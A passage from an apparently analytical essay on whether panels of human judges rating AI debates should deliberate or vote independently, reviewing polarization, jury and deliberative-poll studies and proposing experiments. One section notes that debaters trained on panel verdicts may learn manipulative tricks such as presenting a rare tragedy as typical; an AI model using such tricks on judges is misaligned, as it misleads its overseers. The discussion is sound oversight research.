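Each side moved further toward its own end in discussions without a moderator and rules, while in discussions with them, opponents became a little less extreme and supporters did not move. Across both sides combined, people's views became 0.31 points more extreme in the free discussions and 0.16 points less extreme in the moderated ones. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) drew the same conclusion about free discussion and discussion with rules in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*

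The two conditions differed by 0.47 points out of 14, a modest effect equivalent to about a third of a point on a ten-point scale. The effect is probably real, since a difference this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. But the test treats participants as independent, and they talked to each other for two hours, so the true uncertainty is greater. The opponents' shift of a quarter point in free discussion, taken alone, could easily be due to chance.

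Groups received both the moderator and the rules or neither, so the effects of the two can't be separated. J-PAL reports that when Farrar and colleagues told some moderators to be active and others to be passive, it made no difference to participants' opinions, which gives some reason to doubt that a more active moderator helps. But their participants were in Deliberative Polls, where the briefing already serves some of the same purposes as a moderator.

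Rules can make members of a like-minded group look harder at their arguments, but can't give them arguments that none of them know. If all nine judges favored telling the parents, a moderator could ask the judges what the teenager would say to them, or which of their reasons would persuade a parent who had once been kicked out of home. Someone on the panel may well have an answer that would never have come up while everyone agreed.

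Like-minded groups also held fairly steady in a Deliberative Poll for American students. In *How College Students Can Depolarize*, Khan and Siu analyzed 541 current and former college students who met online in May 2021. About 61 percent were Democrats and 7 percent Republicans. The platform displayed arguments for and against each proposal, and its automated moderator prompted quiet members. On seven of twelve proposals, the average moved toward the middle. Three of these changes were statistically significant, with support falling for a regional minimum wage, a $15 minimum wage and electing the president by popular vote. Support for some other voting reforms became more extreme.

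Groups with at least one conservative moderated more than groups with none. Even in groups without a conservative, opinions on the economic proposals tended to stay the same or moderate, and Democrats in Dallas had also become less supportive of several progressive economic proposals. Seven out of twelve is close to what coin flips would give, so the study is better evidence against a strong tendency toward the extremes than for a general tendency toward the middle. Khan and Siu also report that 91 percent of participants moderated on at least one proposal, but this means little because if each answer had only a one in five chance of moving toward the middle by accident, 93 percent of people would moderate at least once in twelve answers.

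The wider literature points the same way. *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), a systematic review, covers 80 published studies of group discussion, from short classroom exercises to citizens' assemblies. These are the shares of studies reporting each result, with inconclusive ones left out:

| | Studies | More polarization | Less polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded or otherwise similar groups | 11 | 64% | 27% |
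| Diverse groups | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |

Counts like these can't separate the two causes, because researchers who hire facilitators also tend to recruit diverse groups. The academic field predicts the result about as well as the design does. Discussion reduced polarization in 59 percent of the political science studies and 16 percent of the social psychology studies. Political scientists mostly study events designed to bring people together, while psychologists often study brief conversations in small groups, and both may find it easier to publish what their field expects. The reviewers also suggest that facilitators may unintentionally reveal to participants what the organizers hope to see.

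### Requiring agreement

A demand for consensus might also explain the difference, since the Colorado groups had one and the Deliberative Polls didn't, but it has had surprisingly little effect in experiments that vary it. In *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power*, Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010) randomly assigned 135 Finns to groups that either voted by secret ballot or wrote a common statement on whether to build a sixth nuclear power plant. Opinions changed in much the same way in both kinds of group, and social pressure didn't consistently differ. People learned more in the groups that wrote a statement. But the demand for consensus was mild, because the organizers told these groups not to force an agreement and let them record a split.

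Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, used a stricter version. They gave each of 216 people in Germany, mostly students, ten points worth €0.50 each, to keep or to donate to a local refugee organization. Participants first decided alone. They then chatted anonymously in groups of three for up to 15 minutes and voted on how much to keep. In some sessions the median vote counted, and in others all three had to agree or the group could allocate nothing. Finally, participants decided alone again. The table gives the average number of points they chose to keep:

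| | Alone | Group vote | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups of selfish people | 9.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Like-minded groups of generous people | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Mixed groups | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

The averages moved toward an even split in all three kinds of group, although the small change among generous people could be due to chance. The voting rule made no significant difference overall, but in groups of like-minded selfish people, votes were lower under unanimity than under the median rule (6.8 points against 7.6). Of the 37 groups that could have used the median, 29 ended up unanimous anyway. So judges may still seek a unanimous verdict when a company stops requiring one.

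Once people were alone again, they returned to roughly their initial choices. Jachimowicz and Puppe take this as a sign that few had been persuaded. In the chats, appeals to fairness were more common than arguments for keeping more or for keeping less, and selfish members often proposed keeping less than they had kept in private. They seem to have voted for what they could comfortably defend to two strangers. The 2026 version of the paper, *Deliberation and Polarization*, calls deliberation a "temporary depolarizing mechanism".

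An even split is an obvious compromise when people divide money, but the midpoint of the scale in the teenager's case is not, because a rating of 5 only means that the judges failed to decide. Judges who wanted to sound respectable might move toward whichever answer seemed more caring, which could be either one. The German result is therefore more useful as a warning about joint verdicts in general than as a reason to expect moderate ones. If the company asks for a single panel rating, the judges may give a number that they would reject an hour later.

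### Ceilings, regression to the mean and definitions

Some of the disagreement between these studies could come from how researchers measure opinions. People at the end of a scale can only move inward. The selfish participants in Germany started at 9.0 out of 10, so their average could become at most one point more selfish. A ceiling like this can hide polarization, but it can't explain why their votes fell by almost two points. The ceiling was a smaller problem at the budget event, where only about 8 percent of liberals, and no conservatives, had chosen the most extreme answer on every question used to place them on the scale.

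Regression to the mean makes like-minded groups appear to moderate a little, even if discussion has no effect. A judge whose settled view is 7 might give an 8 one day and a 6 the next. Researchers usually form like-minded groups by selecting everyone whose first answer passes a cutoff, such as 8 or more. This includes some people who answered higher than usual that day, and they will tend to answer lower next time even if they have talked to nobody.

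The Finnish immigration experiment had a control group of 369 people who only filled in questionnaires. In that group, critics of immigration became 0.49 points more favorable to it and supporters became 0.51 points less favorable. Critics in like-minded groups became 0.67 points more favorable right after the discussion, so less than 0.2 points of their shift can be attributed to the discussion itself. Critics in mixed groups shifted by 1.79 points, which leaves about 1.3, although they started with more extreme views and so could be expected to regress more toward the mean. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more favorable, so they polarized by more than half a point relative to supporters in the control group.

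After this correction, the experiment is weaker evidence that moderators and rules lead like-minded groups to moderate, and stronger evidence that mixing matters for people on one side. The correction doesn't fully restore the law of group polarization, because the like-minded critics still did not become more hostile. They also gained another 0.4 points over the next three weeks, when there was no control group.

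The Swedish-language experiment holds up better because the researchers randomly assigned people to talk with or without a moderator. The two conditions started from nearly identical averages, so regression to the mean should have affected both equally. Regression would also have pulled people toward the average, so the measured polarization in the free discussions is, if anything, an underestimate. Regression can't explain the German result either. The selfish participants kept 8.6 points when they were alone again, so regression could account for at most about half a point of their earlier drop.

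Researchers also use "polarization" to mean different things. Of the 53 studies of political ideas in the systematic review, 27 looked for a group moving toward one extreme and 19 for people moving apart toward opposite ones. The budget study looked for an effect that gets stronger among like-minded people. Jachimowicz and Puppe compared joint decisions with private ones. By the definitions used for panels, they found a choice shift toward the middle and almost no lasting movement in private opinion. Their study and the Colorado experiment can both be right, because the Colorado results concern what people wrote down privately afterward.

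### Random panels are often lopsided

On this evidence, both explanations are partly right. Rules and a moderator can probably keep a like-minded group from becoming more extreme, and the mix of people affects how far the group's views move and in which direction. If a company draws nine judges at random and hires a moderator, it has addressed the rules, but chance still determines the mix of judges.

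Suppose that 70 percent of the public would favor telling the parents after reading the debate. The chance that exactly *k* of nine random judges favor it is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of nine, times 0.7 to the power of *k*, times 0.3 to the power of 9 − *k*. For seven judges, that is 36 × 0.0824 × 0.09, or 26.7 percent. The full results are as follows:

| Judges for and against telling | Share of panels |
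|---|---|
| 9–0 | 4.0% |
| 8–1 | 15.6% |
| 7–2 | 26.7% |
| 6–3 | 26.7% |
| 5–4 | 17.2% |
| Majority against | 9.9% |

Only 4 percent of panels are true enclaves, but about 46 percent split at least 7–2 in favor of telling. The share with such a split would be 23 percent if 60 percent of the public favored telling, and 74 percent if 80 percent did. Random selection makes panels representative on average but still produces many panels with a minority of two people or fewer.

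It is unclear whether a 7–2 panel behaves like an enclave. The Finnish experiments used groups that were entirely on one side or evenly split, so they did not directly test the cases in between. Seven people who favor telling will probably know more arguments for it than two opponents know against it. But two dissenters can support each other, and in Asch's experiment a single ally removed most of the conformity. Deliberative Polls also assign people to groups at random, so many of their groups must have been lopsided, yet the groups did not usually polarize. But those groups averaged about 15 members, and with the public split 70 to 30, only about 30 percent of groups that size would have a majority of 12–3 or more.

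The company could avoid the problem by seating judges according to their first private rating. It would have a larger pool read and rate the debate, then fill each panel with five people from one side and four from the other. Everyone would hear both sides from people who believe them, which a briefing or a moderator can't fully replace. Finding four opponents in a public that is 70 percent in favor means recruiting about 13 people on average. Those not needed for the panel could still vote independently.

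The drawback is that the panel no longer resembles the public. If five supporters of telling and four opponents confer, and only one judge, a supporter, changes sides, the panel votes 5–4 against telling. To correct for this, the company could weight the votes. The five original supporters represent 70 percent of the public, so each counts for 14 percent, and the four opponents count for 7.5 percent each. The weighted result is 56 percent in favor of telling.

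Weighting the votes is statistically defensible, but it is an awkward procedure because some judges' votes count for almost twice as much as others'. It also requires a good estimate of the 70 percent, and it can't correct for the effects of the conversation itself. In the general public, a supporter of telling would meet more supporters than opponents, so judges on an evenly split panel form their opinions in a conversation the public would not have. Advocates of conferring may consider that an advantage, but people who want the panel to be a sample of the public won't.

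A better compromise in this case is to spread the minority evenly across panels. If the company needs ten panels, it can recruit 90 judges, of whom about 63 will favor telling and 27 will oppose it, and split most panels 6–3 and the rest 7–2. No panel would be an enclave, every vote would count the same, and the ten panels together would still mirror the pool. The method helps less as opinion becomes more one-sided. With 80 percent in favor, each panel would have only one or two opponents, and the company would have to choose between a representative panel and a balanced one.

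Even in an evenly split group, one side can change its views much more than the other. In the Finnish groups with four critics and four supporters of immigration, the critics moved by almost two points and the supporters hardly moved. The critics may have heard better arguments, or they may have found their own position harder to defend in front of strangers, but the even split alone isn't enough to tell which.

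### An experiment that would settle it

No study has varied both group composition and discussion rules while holding everything else fixed. To do so, researchers could have people read the same AI debate and rate it privately, then randomly assign those on each side to panels that split 9–0, 7–2 or 5–4. Half the panels of each kind would have a moderator and rules, and the other half would talk freely for the same length of time. Everyone would then rate the debate privately again.

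The researchers would need some panels that lean toward telling and some that lean against it. If they tested only panels that leaned toward telling, they couldn't distinguish polarization from a general drift toward telling, like the drift toward tolerance in Finland. They would also need people who rate the question twice without conferring. Grönlund and Herne, in *Experimental methods*, mention another possible comparison, with people who write down their ideas alone, which would show how much of the change comes from thinking about the question for longer.

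If the rules determine whether a panel polarizes, unmoderated panels should polarize and moderated ones should not, even when the first ballot is 9–0. If composition determines it, 9–0 panels should polarize with or without a moderator, and 5–4 panels should not polarize in either case. A third possibility is that a moderator makes a difference only on lopsided panels, in which case a company could save the expense whenever the first ballots were close.

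Such an experiment would be affordable if the effects were large. Suppose changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.25 within a panel. About 20 panels with a moderator and 20 without would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference in how far the panels' averages move. Detecting a difference of a third of a point, as in the Swedish-language experiment, would take about 180 panels of each kind, or more than 3,000 judges.

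## What discussion adds after judges have heard both sides

In most of the polarization experiments, people started talking with only a fact sheet or nothing at all. The nine citizens start with a transcript in which two capable debaters argue for and against telling the parents and answer each other's points. Advocates of independent voting think this leaves the judges little to tell each other, so discussion would mainly add social pressure. Advocates of conferring point out that someone can read both sides and still miss a passage, fall for a trick, or find no answer to the reason that matters most to them.

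### Fewer new arguments, the same pressure

If like-minded people polarize because they tell each other new arguments for their own side, a debate should weaken the effect by giving everyone arguments for both sides. The three judges each knew two arguments for telling that the others didn't, and all three knew the same argument against it. After exchanging these arguments, they went from about 6.7 to 8.6.

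Now suppose they first read a debate with five arguments on each side. The five against include the one they already knew, but the five for telling are all new. Each judge then knows seven arguments for telling and five against, which gives a rating of 5.8. After the exchange, each knows eleven for and five against, and the rating rises to 6.9, an increase of about one point, compared with almost two without the debate. If the debaters had already made all six of the judges' own arguments for telling, the exchange would not change the rating.

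Hearing the debate doesn't weaken social comparison. The transcript doesn't show judges what the other eight think, so a judge who wants to seem at least as protective as the rest of the panel will still adjust their position once discussion starts. If Teger and Pruitt's result for people who only learned each other's positions applies here, a panel with no new arguments could still polarize about half as much as one with many. That shift would be less justified, because it would come from comparison rather than argument.

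All of this assumes the judges take in the whole transcript. After a long debate, they will remember different parts of it, and those who lean toward telling may mostly remember the arguments for telling. Discussion could then polarize them by reminding them of arguments they have all read.

### Separating the reading from the talking

Most Deliberative Polls can't show how much discussion adds beyond reading the briefing, because organizers survey participants only before they see it and after the event ends. A few researchers have also surveyed participants in between, or given some people the information without the discussion.

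Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), followed the attitudes of a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. The jurors changed their attitudes more while receiving information than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer call what happened in the information phase "deliberation within", meaning that people weigh the arguments in their own heads. The Equality by Lot blog post *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) cites this jury to support the stronger claim that jurors need balanced arguments and evidence but should not talk to each other.

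One jury is weak evidence for that. The jurors also received the information first, when their views had the most room to change. If they had talked before hearing the evidence, discussion might have produced the larger change.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects* (2010), dealt with the problem of order by running an experiment inside a Deliberative Poll. In March 2002, 133 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns met for a weekend to discuss two issues. One was whether the local airport should expand its passenger service, and the other was whether towns should share the property taxes they collect from new businesses. Everyone had received a briefing on both. The organizers randomly assigned half of the sixteen small groups to start with the airport and half to start with tax sharing, and surveyed everyone before the groups swapped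 topics. These are the changes in average opinion up to that point, on scales from −1 to 1:

| | People who had discussed this issue | People who had discussed the other issue |
|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing (toward voluntary or state-encouraged sharing) | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Airport (toward ending passenger service) | 0.17 | 0.09 |

On tax sharing, the briefing alone changed nobody's view, and all of the change came from the morning's discussion. People who had discussed the issue also gained 40 percentage points on two factual questions about it, while the others gained 6. On the airport, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

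Farrar and colleagues think the airport was more familiar than tax sharing. In the previous year, the main regional newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned tax sharing seven times. The weekend mostly made people less sure about the airport. According to the Yale Daily News, 73 percent supported expansion both before and after, but the share who strongly agreed fell from 49 to 41 percent.

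Like the airport participants, judges who have just read a debate have already seen the main arguments. But the people of New Haven had also had months to settle their opinions, while the nine citizens may have first thought about the teenager half an hour ago. Discussion should move judges little if its effect is limited by familiarity with the arguments, but it could still move them a lot if the limit comes from settled opinions.

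The largest experiment of this kind took place in Tanzania after natural gas was discovered there. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 2,000 adults across the country. They showed 702 of them, chosen at random, a half-hour video with arguments for and against various uses of the gas, and invited 401 of those viewers to two days of discussion in Dar es Salaam. Weeks later, people who had only watched the video knew slightly more about the gas, but their policy opinions had not changed significantly on any of five topics. The opinions of those invited to the discussion had moved by about 0.3 standard deviations on three topics and by half as much on a fourth. According to the Center for Global Development, 62 percent of the control group wanted to sell the gas for revenue instead of using it for cheap electricity, compared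 with 65 percent of those who saw only the video and 76 percent of those who also deliberated.

Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself changed participants' opinions. But they compared half an hour of video with two full days that included time questioning experts. The New Haven sessions included expert panels too. In a citizens' jury, by contrast, participants normally hear experts during the information phase. The three studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to, because opinions changed most in whichever phase included experts.

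If so, the New Haven and Tanzanian results probably overstate what nine judges would gain from talking only to each other. A debate already does some of what an expert panel does, since each side has to answer the other. But the judges can't ask questions of their own, and the company could change that by letting them question the debaters.

### An answer to one's own reason

Debaters argue for an imagined reader, so they may never address a particular judge's deciding reason, but a fellow judge can. Suppose one of the nine judges says she favors telling because the parents could drive to the bus station. Another judge might ask what she expects to happen in the car on the way home, a question no debater could have aimed at her.

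Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, studied a 2004 online Deliberative Poll in which 264 Americans in 15 groups discussed issues such as Iraq and free trade for five hours. Coders recorded whom each statement addressed and how well the speaker justified it. Speakers gave some justification for about 89 percent of the statements they addressed to a particular person, compared with 69 percent of those they addressed to the whole group.

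Participants tended to move toward the views of people who had given them reasons. For each justified statement from a more liberal participant, the person addressed ended up 0.2 to 0.3 points more liberal on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative participants had smaller effects, on three of the four issues. Gains in knowledge did not predict changes of opinion. This fits the New Haven result for the airport, since people had also heard about these issues for years. Participants did not consistently move toward the extremes. On nine questions, the average person became more extreme on 2.4, moved toward the middle on 2.2 and did not move on the rest.

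Regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern, because people who gave an unusually conservative answer in the first survey also had more liberal groupmates to hear from. Westwood adjusted for how far people started from their group's median, but not for which side they started on. People who seem open to persuasion may also attract more replies.

Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in the transcripts they analyzed. They scored each statement from 0 (against the proposal) to 2 (for it). A group whose statements averaged 1.5 moved about 0.8 points further toward the proposal, on a ten-point scale, than a group whose statements averaged 1. Participants who said nothing about a proposal (28 percent on average) moved in the same direction by about three quarters as much. Good justifications strengthened the link between statements and opinion change for them too, so people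 can respond to what they hear without arguing aloud.

This result is only partly encouraging for advocates of conferring. The researchers' language model gave high marks for justification to statements with "examples or anecdotes", so a moving but unrepresentative story would count as a good justification. The first survey also came before the briefing, so a persuasive briefing could have changed people's opinions and led them to speak in its favor. The discussion would then only have reflected a change that had already happened.

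Changes in judges' ratings can also be a misleading measure of what discussion adds. Myers and Mendelberg (2013) point out in *Political Deliberation* that manipulation changes opinions too, and that people who discuss an issue well may find they were right to begin with. If all nine judges kept their ratings after an hour's discussion, some might still have much better reasons for them than before.

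### What juries remember

Poama cites two studies that differ widely on how much deliberation improves memory of a trial. In the mock-jury research of Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, individual jurors correctly remembered 59 percent of the testimony, while juries correctly remembered 93 percent after deliberating. Pritchard and Keenan found that deliberation improved memory by only 1 percent for central facts and 6 percent for peripheral ones, which had no bearing on the verdict.

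The 93 percent figure describes juries as groups, and a group can remember more without anyone's memory improving. If three people each remember a random 59 percent of the facts, the chance that all three forget a given fact is 0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41, or about 7 percent, so together they remember about 93 percent. A jury has twelve people, so its members could have pooled more than 93 percent. Pritchard and Keenan suspected that confident jurors, who had slightly more control over the discussion, were not always the ones who remembered correctly.

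Judges who have a transcript rarely need each other to remember what was said, but discussion may still help them notice what they missed. In a forty-page transcript, a judge could easily skim the paragraph in which one debater admits that the model has no way to check the teenager's age, and another judge who noticed it can read it aloud in ten seconds.

Judges who expect to confer may read less carefully. Poama cites jury researchers' worry that members of larger groups feel less responsible for contributing, so important information may never come up. A company could guard against this by requiring each judge to give a private rating, with written reasons, before the discussion.

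### Does discussion correct shared biases?

Poama's survey of jury research contains evidence on both sides for almost every kind of bias:

| Influence on jurors | Evidence that discussion helps | Evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed expert testimony | Jurors became better at spotting it | In a death-penalty case, the effect was very weak at best |
| Inadmissible evidence | Juries that deliberated were better at disregarding it | They disregarded the prosecution's but not the defense's |
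| Publicity before the trial | None cited | Discussion increased its influence |
| The defendant's looks | Discussion reduced or removed their influence | Looks influenced jurors only after discussion |
| Stereotypes | Discussion weakened those that jurors brought with them | It strengthened those that the trial had activated |

Some of these conflicts may arise because the effect of discussion depends on how close the case is. Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan found in 1999 that deliberation reduced bias when the evidence made conviction either very likely or very unlikely, but increased it in cases between those extremes. Contested value questions are close by nature, so this evidence suggests that discussion is most likely to worsen a shared bias on those questions.

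But voting alone would produce a similar pattern. Suppose a bias raises the share of people who favor telling from 50 to 60 percent. The chance that a majority of nine independent judges favors telling then rises from 50 to 73 percent, so voting more than doubles the bias's effect. If the same bias raises the share from 80 to 90 percent, the chance of a majority rises only from 98 to 99.9 percent. A jury that talks and then goes along with its initial majority would show the same amplification. To attribute the amplification to discussion, researchers have to compare conferring juries with majority votes by jurors who don't confer, not just with single jurors.

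Kramer, Kerr and Carroll's 1990 study of pretrial publicity suggests that discussion can itself do harm. They attributed the publicity's growing influence to less confident jurors being easier to win over toward the end of deliberation. If those who fall for a misleading story are also the most certain, they will tend to persuade those who had doubts.

Salerno and McCauley's study of flawed expert testimony is the most encouraging for panels. They suggest that jurors who had followed the cross-examination closely made the others take it into account. A debater's rebuttal serves the same purpose as a cross-examination. If a rebuttal exposes a false claim on page 30 and only four of the nine judges read that page carefully, discussion gives the other five a second chance to learn about it.

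### Misleading debaters

Suppose the debater who favors telling opens with a harrowing account of a runaway who died, and presents it as typical. Each judge has a 70 percent chance of falling for this and voting to tell. Those who notice that such cases are rare vote against. The panel's chance of a misled verdict depends on how many judges have to notice the trick before they can convince the rest:

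| Procedure | Chance that the trick decides the verdict |
|---|---|
| Independent vote | 90% |
| Discussion in which the initial majority always prevails | 90% |
| Discussion in which three judges who noticed can convince the rest | 46% |
| Discussion in which two can | 20% |
| Discussion in which one can | 4% |

Voting independently doesn't protect the verdict here, because the debater has already led most of the judges into the same error. The calculation assumes that discussion never misleads a judge who noticed the trick, except when the majority always prevails. In that case, the verdict is no worse than under an independent vote, but it is unanimous, so the company would lose the warning that a split vote provides.

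The number of judges needed to counter a debater's manipulation probably depends on the kind of manipulation. A single judge can expose a misquotation by pointing to the page. It is much harder to talk eight people out of the feeling left by a tragic story, and the judge who tries may seem callous. In the mock-jury finding on stereotypes, discussion strengthened the ones that the trial itself had activated, so discussion among judges may also strengthen reactions that a manipulative debater provoked during the debate.

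If the company trains its debaters on panel verdicts, the procedure also affects which tricks they learn. Training on independent votes rewards whatever persuades most judges individually. Training on the verdicts of conferring panels rewards easily exposed tricks less, but it could reward slogans and stories that judges like to repeat to each other. No procedure helps with a bias that all nine judges share and none recognizes.

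### How sharing evidence can make a panel wrong

Even honest, unbiased judges can mislead each other, as Bauer and Haret (2026) show with a mathematical model of deliberation in *You All Need to Hear This*. In the model, every item of evidence counts equally, and the correct answer is the one with more evidence in its favor. Each person starts with a few items and votes for the side with more. Anyone who disagrees with the majority then reveals all their evidence for their own side. Everyone adds it to what they know and votes again, until nobody who disagrees has anything left to reveal.

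In their example, five items support the better answer and four support the worse one. Three people hold three items each. To apply it to the teenager, suppose that telling the parents is the better answer and that no two judges hold the same item:

| | Evidence at first | Vote | Evidence after one round | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 for telling, 1 against | Tell | 2 for telling, 3 against | Don't tell |
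| Judge 2 | 2 for telling, 1 against | Tell | 2 for telling, 3 against | Don't tell |
| Judge 3 | 1 for telling, 2 against | Don't tell | 1 for telling, 2 against | Don't tell |

The panel begins with a correct 2–1 majority. Judge 3 disagrees and reveals two items against telling, which persuade both of the other judges to switch. The vote is now 3–0 for the worse answer, and the discussion ends because nobody disagrees. Together, the three judges hold all nine items. If they had shared them all, they would have seen five for telling and four against.

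Bauer and Haret then prove a theorem about very large groups. Let *m* be the total number of items, of which ℓ support the better answer and *m* − ℓ the worse one, and let each person start with *k* random items, where *k* is odd. As the group grows, the outcome becomes practically certain:

- If *k* is at most *m* − ℓ, the group ends up with the worse answer.
- If *k* is more than *m* − ℓ but less than *m*(*m* − ℓ − 1)/ℓ, the group switches to the worse answer and then recovers.
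- If *k* is more than *m*(*m* − ℓ + 1)/ℓ, the group stays with the better answer throughout.

When 60 of 100 items support the better answer, people who start with 39 items or fewer end up wrong. Those who start with 41 to 63 go wrong and then recover, and those who start with 69 or more stay right throughout. The theorem doesn't cover starting numbers between 63 and 69.

In a large group, the members of the minority together hold all 40 items of evidence for the worse answer. Once they reveal them, everyone knows all 40. If each person started with 39 items, nobody in the majority can know more than 39 for the better answer, so they all switch to the worse one and the discussion ends. If each person started with 41, a few may happen to have more than 40 for the better answer. They keep their answer, are now in the minority, and reveal their own evidence, which brings everyone back to the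 better answer.

Such people can be very rare. In the nine-item example, a large group would recover if everyone started with five items, but only because about one person in 126 starts with all five items for the better answer. A panel of nine has only a 7 percent chance of including one. Bauer and Haret concede that the range in which groups fail is probably the more realistic one, because people rarely look into a question so thoroughly before forming an opinion.

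A good debate is a partial remedy. If the debaters bring up all nine items and the judges absorb them all, each judge knows before the discussion that five items favor one side and four the other, and has nothing new to tell the rest. The danger returns if each judge takes in only a third of the transcript. A moderator could reduce it by asking for the reasons on both sides even after everyone agrees.

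In simulations, Bauer and Haret varied how easily people came across the evidence for each side. Groups that started with few pieces of evidence did well when the evidence for the better answer was somewhat harder to find, because its supporters began as a minority and so were the ones who spoke up. The groups failed when that evidence was so hard to find that the better answer had hardly any supporters. The model therefore implies that discussion would correct a panel that a misleading debater had mostly won over to the worse side, as long as a few judges resisted, but could turn a narrow majority for the right answer into a majority for the wrong one.

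Real discussions differ from the model. Bauer and Haret acknowledge that people can reject evidence or reveal it strategically. Supporters of the majority also talk, and Myers and Mendelberg cite research suggesting that groups may focus too much on what majority members know. The model therefore probably exaggerates how easily a minority prevails. It better supports the conclusion that a unanimous panel may not have voiced its best arguments.

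### Finding out what the talk contributes

Researchers could settle much of this by having people read the same AI debate, rate it privately, and then spend half an hour in one of four randomly assigned ways:

- rereading the transcript alone
- rereading it after seeing the other judges' ratings
- reading the other judges' written reasons, without their ratings
- discussing the debate as a panel

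Everyone would then rate the debate again. If panels that talk change no more than people who reread alone, discussion adds little beyond time to think. If seeing the ratings changes people as much as talking does, conformity is a likely explanation, and the company should keep its judges apart. If reading the reasons has most of the effect of talking, judges could exchange written reasons instead of meeting. An effect that appears only in live discussion would be harder to interpret, because it could come from direct answers like those Westwood studied or from face-to-face pressure.

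Comparing short and long debates is another way to test whether discussion affects judges' votes mainly by supplying arguments that the debaters left out. If it does, discussion should matter less after a long debate. If it matters just as much, missing arguments are probably not the main reason.

To test whether conferring protects judges from misleading debaters, the researchers could add a misleading passage to some transcripts, such as a misquotation that the opponent corrects in a single line or a rare tragedy presented as typical. Other judges would rate a version without the passage. Their ratings would provide a benchmark even on a contested value question, because the researchers can measure how far the passage shifted judges' ratings without knowing the right answer. Conferring protects judges if it moves their ratings back toward the benchmark more than rereading does, and makes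 them more vulnerable if it moves their ratings further away.

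## Discussion of values compared with discussion of facts

Some of the best evidence for conferring comes from questions with a right answer. Small groups in Buenos Aires estimated the height of the Eiffel Tower more accurately after talking, and mock jurors got better at spotting flawed testimony. Whether conferring would also help judges with the teenager's case depends on how people persuade each other when nobody can prove a point. Value questions also raise the problem of how to tell a good change of opinion from a bad one, which the factual studies don't face.

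### When one person can convince a group

In a chapter of Keshmirian's doctoral dissertation on moral judgment in groups, Keshmirian and the philosopher Sofia Bonicalzi describe the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's continuum of group tasks. At one end are intellective tasks, such as solving an equation, where someone who has the right answer can demonstrate it. At the other end are judgmental tasks, such as picking the winner of a beauty contest, where nobody can demonstrate an answer and the group can only negotiate between preferences.

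Having the right answer is not enough to demonstrate it. In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis listed four conditions:

1. The group accepts a common system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
2. The group has enough information to work out the answer.
3. Members who don't have the answer know enough to recognize it when they see it.
4. The member who has it is able and willing to explain it, and has time to do so.

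Suppose a debater says that 30 out of 250 runaways came to harm and calls this one in five. A judge who does the division gets 12 percent, and the others can check that figure in seconds. If each of the nine judges has a 20 percent chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87 percent, so a panel that talks will usually catch the error. If the judges don't talk, a majority will notice it only 2 percent of the time.

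Nobody can show in the same way that a child's trust matters more than a night's safety. The first condition isn't met, because the judges share no system for weighing one against the other. They can follow every step of a dissenter's reasoning and still disagree. The dissenter has to hope that the others already care about the value and have overlooked how it applies, so the majority usually has the advantage.

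Some factual questions are as hard to settle in a discussion as questions of value. There is a true answer to whether teenagers stop confiding in a model that reports them, but nine citizens in a room can't find it out. The second condition therefore fails, and they will probably argue about the question much as they argue about values. The effect of conferring thus depends on whether judges can demonstrate a point to each other, which depends only partly on whether the point is factual.

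Keshmirian and Bonicalzi place moral questions between the two ends. They review research in which people treated many moral convictions as almost as objective as scientific facts, but tended to think that controversial questions had no universally correct answer. One judge may therefore see the discussion as a search for the truth while another sees it as a negotiation. Keshmirian and Bonicalzi also cite evidence that strong moral convictions resist majority influence, so people don't necessarily give in more easily when their view can't be proved right.

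### Reasons and pressure

Kaplan and Miller (1987), in *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, tested whether the type of question changes how group members influence each other. Informational influence works through facts and arguments, and normative influence through the wish to go along with others. Mock juries in a civil case set either compensatory or punitive damages. Setting compensatory damages is closer to an intellective task because they cover the victim's losses, whereas no calculation gives the right amount for punitive damages. Some juries had to be unanimous, and others decided by majority.

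In one experiment, juries relied more on facts and arguments when they set compensatory damages, and more on appeals to what the group wanted when they set punitive damages, especially if they had to be unanimous. A panel that judges a contested value question by majority vote has one of these two risk factors, because its question is about values but it doesn't have to be unanimous. The decision rule may matter less than this experiment suggests, since it made little difference when Finnish citizens discussed nuclear power or when German students divided money.

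Judges' instructions may also matter. In *Effectiveness of Informational and Normative Influences in Group Decision-Making*, participants exchanged notes with four other group members. The researchers had written the notes they received, using either arguments or pressure to influence them. Arguments had more effect when the instructions stressed finding the best decision, and pressure had more effect when they stressed harmony and consideration. A company could therefore tell its judges that reaching the correct answer matters more than group harmony.

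When judges discuss values, it can be hard to tell a reason from social pressure. If a judge says, "I'd never forgive a machine that kept this from me," a researcher could code this as pressure to agree or as evidence of how parents would feel. If a discussion of values shows a high share of normative influence, this may be partly because what people care about is relevant to the question.

### Agreeing in two minutes

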